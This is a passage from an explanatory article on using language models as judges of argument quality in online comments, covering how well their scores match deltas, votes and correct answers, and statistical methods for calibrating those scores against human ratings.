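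Arnaudo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the winning reply had more concrete examples in 60% of pairs and more outside evidence in 57.5%, while conceding a point made no clear difference. Their comparison is better controlled in one respect, because both replies in a pair answer the same person on the same topic. But longer replies have more room for examples and evidence, so length may explain some of the association.

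Together, the studies suggest that a judge could assess cogency very well and still predict deltas poorly. Deltas are a fairer test of effectiveness than of cogency, though each one records only one reader's reaction.

### Votes

Votes combine many readers' reactions, which makes them less noisy. In a joint post with Brooks, Alejandro Botas describes using GPT-5 models to grade about a quarter of the full posts (not comments) published since 2024 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The models rated qualities such as reasoning and evidence from 1 to 10, and Botas compared the ratings with karma, the forum's vote score.

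With a one-line prompt asking for "holistic epistemic quality", ratings from stronger models correlated more closely with karma. A more careful prompt, with a rubric and context from earlier posts, raised the correlation for GPT-5 mini. Botas takes this as a sign that the ratings track real quality to some extent. The correlations were about the same for posts published before and after the models' training data ended, so the models had probably not memorised the karma scores.

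A model's ratings can still correlate with votes if neither reflects good reasoning. If length correlates at 0.6 with both ratings and karma, and nothing else connects the two, ratings and karma will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An author's fame could have the same effect. Botas acknowledges that some posts reveal who wrote them, and the models' quality ratings did correlate with their estimates of authors' fame.

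Readers also upvote weak arguments. On the same forum, rohinmshah warns in *rohinmshah's shortform* against relying on karma alone as a signal of good reasoning and lists popular posts as examples. Botas asks whether developers could tune a grader to match karma. This tuning would make the grader better at predicting popularity, but if popular posts often contain bad arguments, the grader would also learn to overrate those arguments.

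The blogger philosophybear reports that AI judgements predicted readers' ratings in a book review contest very well, after a correction for the small number of raters. This result is much stronger than any of those for deltas. It may be easier to predict what a group of readers will enjoy on average than what will change one person's mind. But readers can enjoy a badly argued essay, so this result doesn't show that the judge recognises reasoning either.

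### Correct answers

Problems with known answers provide a criterion that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (2022), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues collected 279 written justifications from teams that had worked on logic questions, probability puzzles and tasks such as identifying where someone took a photograph. As in the group's 2023 study, raters chose the better of two justifications, without being told which answer was more accurate.

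Novices chose the justification for the more accurate answer 68% of the time, and six experts in reasoning chose it 78% of the time. (The 2023 figures were slightly lower.) People's judgements of reasoning therefore track accuracy, and training improves them.

The results behind this average vary widely between problems. On a visual pattern puzzle that almost every team solved, novices always preferred the justification for the better answer. On a critical-reasoning question, they did so only 36% of the time. On a probability puzzle that only 7% of teams got right, experts did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Difficulty doesn't explain these differences. Most teams (86%) had solved the critical-reasoning question, yet novices did better when the task was to identify the source of a text. Only 17% of teams solved that task, but novices chose the justification for the better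 answer 77% of the time.

Some raters may also have solved the problem themselves and picked the text that reached the same answer. Their choices would then measure how well they solve problems rather than how well they judge a justification.

The same doubt applies more strongly to language models, which can solve many such problems. In the experiment by Lail and Markham, GPT-5.4 usually gave its highest score to the correct or clearly best answer. But it was rating whole answers, so it may have recognised the right conclusion without assessing the reasoning behind it.

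A better test for a judge would separate the two. Researchers could write good and bad justifications for both right and wrong answers, and check whether the judge's scores follow the justification. Here is how four such texts might look for the question of whether the car proposal lets ambulances into the centre, which it does:

| | Good justification | Bad justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Yes. The proposal lists ambulances among the exempt vehicles." | "Yes. The council would never make a mistake like that." |
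| Wrong answer | "No. The summary on the council's website says no vehicles at all, without exceptions." | "No. The council hates drivers." |

The website summary is invented and, in this example, out of date. If a judge's scores depend on the column, it is scoring the reasoning, and if they depend on the row, it is scoring the answer. The test should leave the proposal out of the prompt, because the text of the proposal would give the judge good grounds for rejecting the summary.

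Even so, this criterion applies only to some comments. There is no established answer to check scores against when the question is whether the centre should close to cars, and a judge that scores arguments about ambulances well might still do badly on questions of value.

### The critique from measurement theory

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language models as judges before establishing that the models work in that role. Their framework, from the social sciences, divides validity into seven parts. Each part raises a different question when applied to comments.

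| Kind of validity | Question about the scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Does the rubric cover every relevant aspect of argument quality? |
| Convergent | Do they correlate with other measures of argument quality? |
| Discriminant | Do they avoid picking up other qualities, such as fluency? |
| Predictive | Do they predict outcomes that should depend on argument quality? |
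| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know about good arguments? |
| Consequential | What happens when a site uses them? |

Early studies of model judges relied mostly on convergent validity, usually a correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid themselves, and that studies often don't ask people and models the same question. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated on qualities such as fluency. Of three studies that tested judges on it, one wrote its own definition of fluency, one gave no definition, and one used the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency". The human raters had compared five summaries side by side on a five-point scale, while the judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ranged from three points to 100. A correlation between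 such different measurements doesn't show what they have in common.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that model judges are usually cheaper than people, but they argue that the price leaves out effects such as lost work for human raters and the energy the models use. They also warn that on contested subjects, a judge's consistency can hide disagreement between people that is worth knowing about.

The strongest reply is that most of these faults lie in how researchers have used judges. A site can give people and the judge the same rubric and scale, alter comments to test for discriminant validity, and keep a separate score for each criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, and conclude that judges can be valuable when people implement them properly. Human raters would also fail several of the seven tests. The experts who rated the Dagstuhl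 arguments agreed only moderately, and the novices who judged justifications often preferred the one for the worse answer.

The comparison with human raters is limited, though, because a person who doubts the Mill Street figure can look it up, and a site with several moderators will usually have some who don't share a particular blind spot. A single model judge applies the same blind spot to every comment, and commenters who discover it can write comments that exploit it.

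## Correcting scores against human ratings

If people have rated some of the comments that a judge scored, a researcher can use their ratings to adjust the judge's scores. This adjustment, called calibration, can remove errors that follow a pattern, such as scoring everything 0.1 too high or marking one forum more generously than another. It can't remove errors that vary unpredictably from comment to comment. It also treats the human ratings as correct, so if the raters overrate courtesy, the corrected scores will have the same bias.

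### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 comments from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.62. People rate a random sample of 200 of them. On this shared sample, the human mean is 0.52 and the judge's mean is 0.60. The correction adds the average gap to the judge's overall mean:

corrected mean = judge's mean on all comments + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the shared sample

This gives 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.54. The judge scored the sample 0.02 lower than the full set, so the sample probably contained slightly weaker comments than average. The correction allows for this difference, but reporting the human mean of 0.52 would not.

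Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, it has no systematic error at any sample size. The typical error of the corrected mean is approximately:

√(variance of judge's scores / number of comments + variance of gaps / number of shared ratings)

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the gaps between them and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20, the typical error is √(0.0625/10,000 + 0.04/200), or 0.014. Almost all of this error comes from the 200 shared ratings, so having the judge score more comments would hardly reduce it. Using the human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would give a typical error of 0.018.

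A weak judge can make the estimate worse. When both sets of scores are equally spread out, the gaps vary less than the human scores only if the correlation between judge and people is above 0.5. Llama-70B's scores for debate arguments correlated with people's at about 0.47, so the simple correction would be slightly less precise than ignoring that judge. Refined versions avoid this by giving a weak judge less weight. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human ratings the combined data are worth, where m is the number of shared ratings, n the number of comments and r the correlation:

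effective number of ratings = m / (1 − r² × (1 − m/n))

With 200 shared ratings and 10,000 comments, a correlation of 0.47 (an r² of about 0.22) makes the data worth about 255 human ratings. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4, and at 0.4 the data would be worth about 329 human ratings. Arawjo advises against using a judge whose r² is below 0.2.

### Comparing groups

A judge may overrate comments from one group more than those from another. Here, it overrates the first forum by 0.10 and the second by 0.02, perhaps because people in the first forum write more politely.

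| | Forum 1 | Forum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mean gap (human minus judge) | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Corrected mean | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Correcting each forum separately reverses their order. A single correction for both, using the average gap of −0.06, would give scores of 0.60 and 0.54 and leave the first forum ahead.

The reversal may still be due to chance. With 5,000 comments and 100 shared ratings per forum, and the same standard deviations as before, the 95% interval for the second forum's lead of 0.02 runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the site has found no clear difference. Establishing a lead that small would take about 1,000 shared ratings per forum.

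Arawjo uses 860 real essays on four topics by American students learning English to demonstrate the problem. Trained raters gave all four topics nearly the same average. On a five-point scale, the average of six language models' scores was 0.15 points too high for essays about being busy and 0.06 points too low for those about distance learning. The models' scores differed between topics by an amount that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0002 in a standard test). Yet weighted kappa between models and people was 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial agreement".

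Correcting each topic with 30 shared ratings removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of shared essays. The corrected analysis reported a false difference in 3.7% of them, the same rate as with human ratings alone. In the main example, the judges' scores added precision, making the estimate from 30 ratings per topic about as precise as one from 47 human ratings alone.

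A judge that agrees closely with human raters can still produce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scales, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, a small bias between groups looks statistically significant.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, the conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time. The false-positive rate was about 10% with just 100 human labels and no model, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

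Corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Arawjo, however, reports that corrected tests of three groups detected real effects about 9 percentage points more often than tests using human labels alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two correction methods at realistic numbers of expert labels and found a trade-off between systematic and random error.

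### Correcting yes-or-no labels

When a judge only labels whether a comment gives a reason, two rates describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is how often it labels a comment "yes" when the comment gives a reason, and specificity is how often it labels a comment "no" when the comment doesn't.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments give a reason, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It correctly labels 180 of the 200 "yes", but also 240 of the other 800. It therefore reports that 42% of comments give a reason, more than twice the true share. In general:

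reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.12/0.6, or 20%. This judge overestimates the share of comments with a reason when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is higher.

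In practice, both rates come from the shared sample and are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore advise giving an interval that covers the uncertainty from both the full set and the shared sample. The squared typical error is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, p is the reported share, t the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge labels n comments, and the shared sample has m₁ comments with a reason and m₀ without one.

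With 10,000 comments and a random shared sample of 200, about 40 of which give a reason, the 95% margin is roughly ±10 percentage points. Human labels alone on the same 200 comments would give ±5.5 points, so using this judge makes the estimate less precise. If both rates were 0.95, the margin would be about ±3.5 points and the judge would be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on public chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

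Lee and colleagues also suggest a small pilot, with about ten examples of each kind, to find out which error rate contributes more uncertainty. Researchers can then label more examples of the kind that affects that rate. The same method extends to the four-point reasons scale, but researchers must estimate the probability that the judge gives each score, for each human score, and rare scores may have too few examples for this.

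If the judge gives continuous scores, turning them into yes-or-no labels wastes information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared the two approaches on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. Calibrating the continuous scores gave intervals about nine times narrower than correcting yes-or-no labels for sensitivity and specificity. However, when the shared sample had a different proportion of "yes" answers from the full set, the yes-or-no method stayed accurate, while the continuous method was off by as much as 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

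### Rescaling continuous scores

Adding a constant corrects the average, but it can't help a judge that crowds its scores into the middle of the scale. Linear rescaling also stretches or compresses the scores:

corrected score = a + b × judge's score

The researcher chooses a and b to fit the human ratings. A more flexible method fits a curve, which can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, changing the shape of the whole distribution. Morandi (2026) compared the two methods in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 200 chatbot answers scored from 1 to 5. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people, and Morandi created the judge's scores by distorting the reference scores.

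| Method | Shared ratings | Error in the mean | Average error per answer | Pearson correlation | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Curve | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Curve | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

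With 100 shared ratings, a was 1.10 and b was 0.86, so a raw score of 3 became 3.68. At that size, the linear method matched the overall distribution better, and Morandi considers the two methods tied on individual answers. With 1,500 ratings, the curve did better on both measures, while the linear method had stopped improving.

Morandi tested no sample sizes between 100 and 1,500, so the size at which the curve becomes the better choice is unknown. The artificial distortion also included a bend that no straight line can undo, which favoured the curve. A site with about 100 shared ratings should probably start with linear rescaling.

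A different aim is to make scores from different judges comparable. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, give each judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as people's:

matched score = human mean + (human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

If people's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, a judge's score of 8 rescales to 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. This places the comment one standard deviation above average on the human scale, but it isn't a prediction of the score people would give. If the judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.3, the best linear prediction is 5 + 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 5.6.

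Züfle and colleagues recommend using a fixed set of 32 human-rated conversations to correct each new judge's scores. They fitted the method on conversations between strangers and tested it on calls about flight bookings. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But when judges had to pick the call in which the task was handled better, none did better than a rule of always picking the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time. People agreed with one another 84% of the time.

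### Why rescaling can't repair a ranking

Suppose a judge gives comment B ("experts agree") 0.8 for its reasons and comment C (ambulances) 0.5, while people prefer C. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores will leave B ahead and the Spearman correlation unchanged. A rising curve can increase the Pearson correlation, as Morandi's did, but only by changing the distances between scores.

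Changing the order of the comments requires information besides their scores. If the shared ratings show that the judge overrates courteous comments by 0.4 on average and scores others correctly, subtracting 0.4 from courteous comments lowers B to 0.4, behind C. But this also takes 0.4 from courteous comments with good reasons, which the judge may not have overrated.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to many groups at once, such as pairs in which one chatbot answer is much longer. The correction can change which answer wins, and it improved the judge's performance on preference benchmarks. It handles a bias most reliably when the researcher names the affected group. Otherwise, its success depends on whether the numerical description of the text captures the judge's error.

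### When the comments change

A correction assumes that the judge's errors on new comments resemble those on the shared sample. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the share of good comments changes, as long as the two rates stay the same. But a change in how people write can alter those rates.

In the earlier example of a judge that rewards fluency, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 at first. Then everyone polishes their comments, and the judge labels all 100 as well argued. Correcting this result with the old sensitivity and specificity gives (1 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 133%, although the true share of well-argued comments is still 50%. A less extreme change would produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

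Landesberg and Narayan propose a "transport test" to check the correction in each new setting. People rate a fresh sample of 50 to 200 texts, and the researcher calculates the average difference between these ratings and the corrected scores. If the correction still works, this difference should be close to 0.

They tested this on answers to 4,961 chatbot prompts, with the more expensive GPT-5 in place of human raters. They fitted a correction to one system's answers and applied it to four others. The correction passed for three but failed for the fourth, a system designed to give unhelpful answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made the unhelpful system's corrected average unusable, but the system still ranked last, so the ranking was usable.

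A site might run the test after a redesign or when AI-written comments become common. Suppose 100 new human ratings average 0.12 below the corrected scores, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The typical error of that average is 0.30/√100, or 0.03, so the gap is probably not due to chance and the site needs a new correction. But a test of this size could easily miss a shift of 0.03. It would also miss errors that cancel out, such as scoring polite comments 0.1 too high and blunt ones 0.1 too low. Checking groups separately can reveal these errors, but each group then needs enough ratings.

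### What each use requires

Comparing large groups is the least demanding use because random errors mostly average out. The researcher still needs to measure the gap between model scores and human ratings separately for each group. Arawjo recommends at least 30 shared ratings per group, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

Randomly assigning people to groups doesn't remove this need if the treatment changes how they write. Arawjo simulates a test of writing instructions that improve feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but shorten it. The judge tends to give longer feedback higher scores, and it scores the improved version 0.08 points lower than the original. With 15 shared ratings per version, the corrected estimate is an improvement of 1.43 points.

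To rank the comments in a thread, the judge doesn't need to get the average score right, but it has to distinguish between comments that may be close in quality. An error that affects only some of them can change the order. A site can estimate how good its rankings are. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects measures such as the share of the top ten results that people consider relevant. The site can use the corrected measures to decide whether a ranking is good enough, but they don't improve the ranking.

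Judging a single comment requires the most accurate scores, because there are no other comments to average out the error. If the judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.47, the best linear prediction of a human rating has a typical error 88% as large as that from giving every comment the average score (√(1 − 0.47²) ≈ 0.88). Some of that error is noise in the human rating itself. Even in Morandi's test, where the correlation was about 0.9, linear rescaling left an average error of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A person should therefore read a comment before a score is used to hide it or penalise its writer. Making scores public also encourages people to write comments aimed at scoring well.

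### What a study should report

A study should name the exact model version and publish the full prompt, including the rubric, any anchor examples and the context shown. It should also give the temperature, the number of runs and how the model's output was turned into a score.

Researchers should choose the model and prompt before looking at the main result, and list any others they tried. Baumann and colleagues found that picking among their models and a few rewordings of the prompt could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. Arawjo adds that the comments used to improve the prompt must be separate from those used for the correction.

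The report should also explain how the researchers chose the shared comments. A random sample from each group is simplest. If they deliberately include more comments of one kind, they need to record each comment's chance of selection and weight the ratings accordingly. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends this approach to unreliable human labels by adding a closer review of a second sample, also drawn with known probabilities.

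Readers also need to know who the human raters were, what instructions they had, how well they agreed and how the researchers combined their ratings. The results should include both raw and corrected scores, the judge's correlation with people in each group, and an interval that allows for uncertainty in the correction. For the two forums, the main result might read:

> The judge scored 5,000 comments from each forum, with means of 0.66 and 0.60. Two trained raters independently scored a random sample of 100 comments per forum, and we averaged their scores. On average, the human scores were 0.10 lower than the judge's in the first forum and 0.02 lower in the second. After correction, the means were 0.56 and 0.58. The difference was 0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.08), so we found no clear difference in argument quality.
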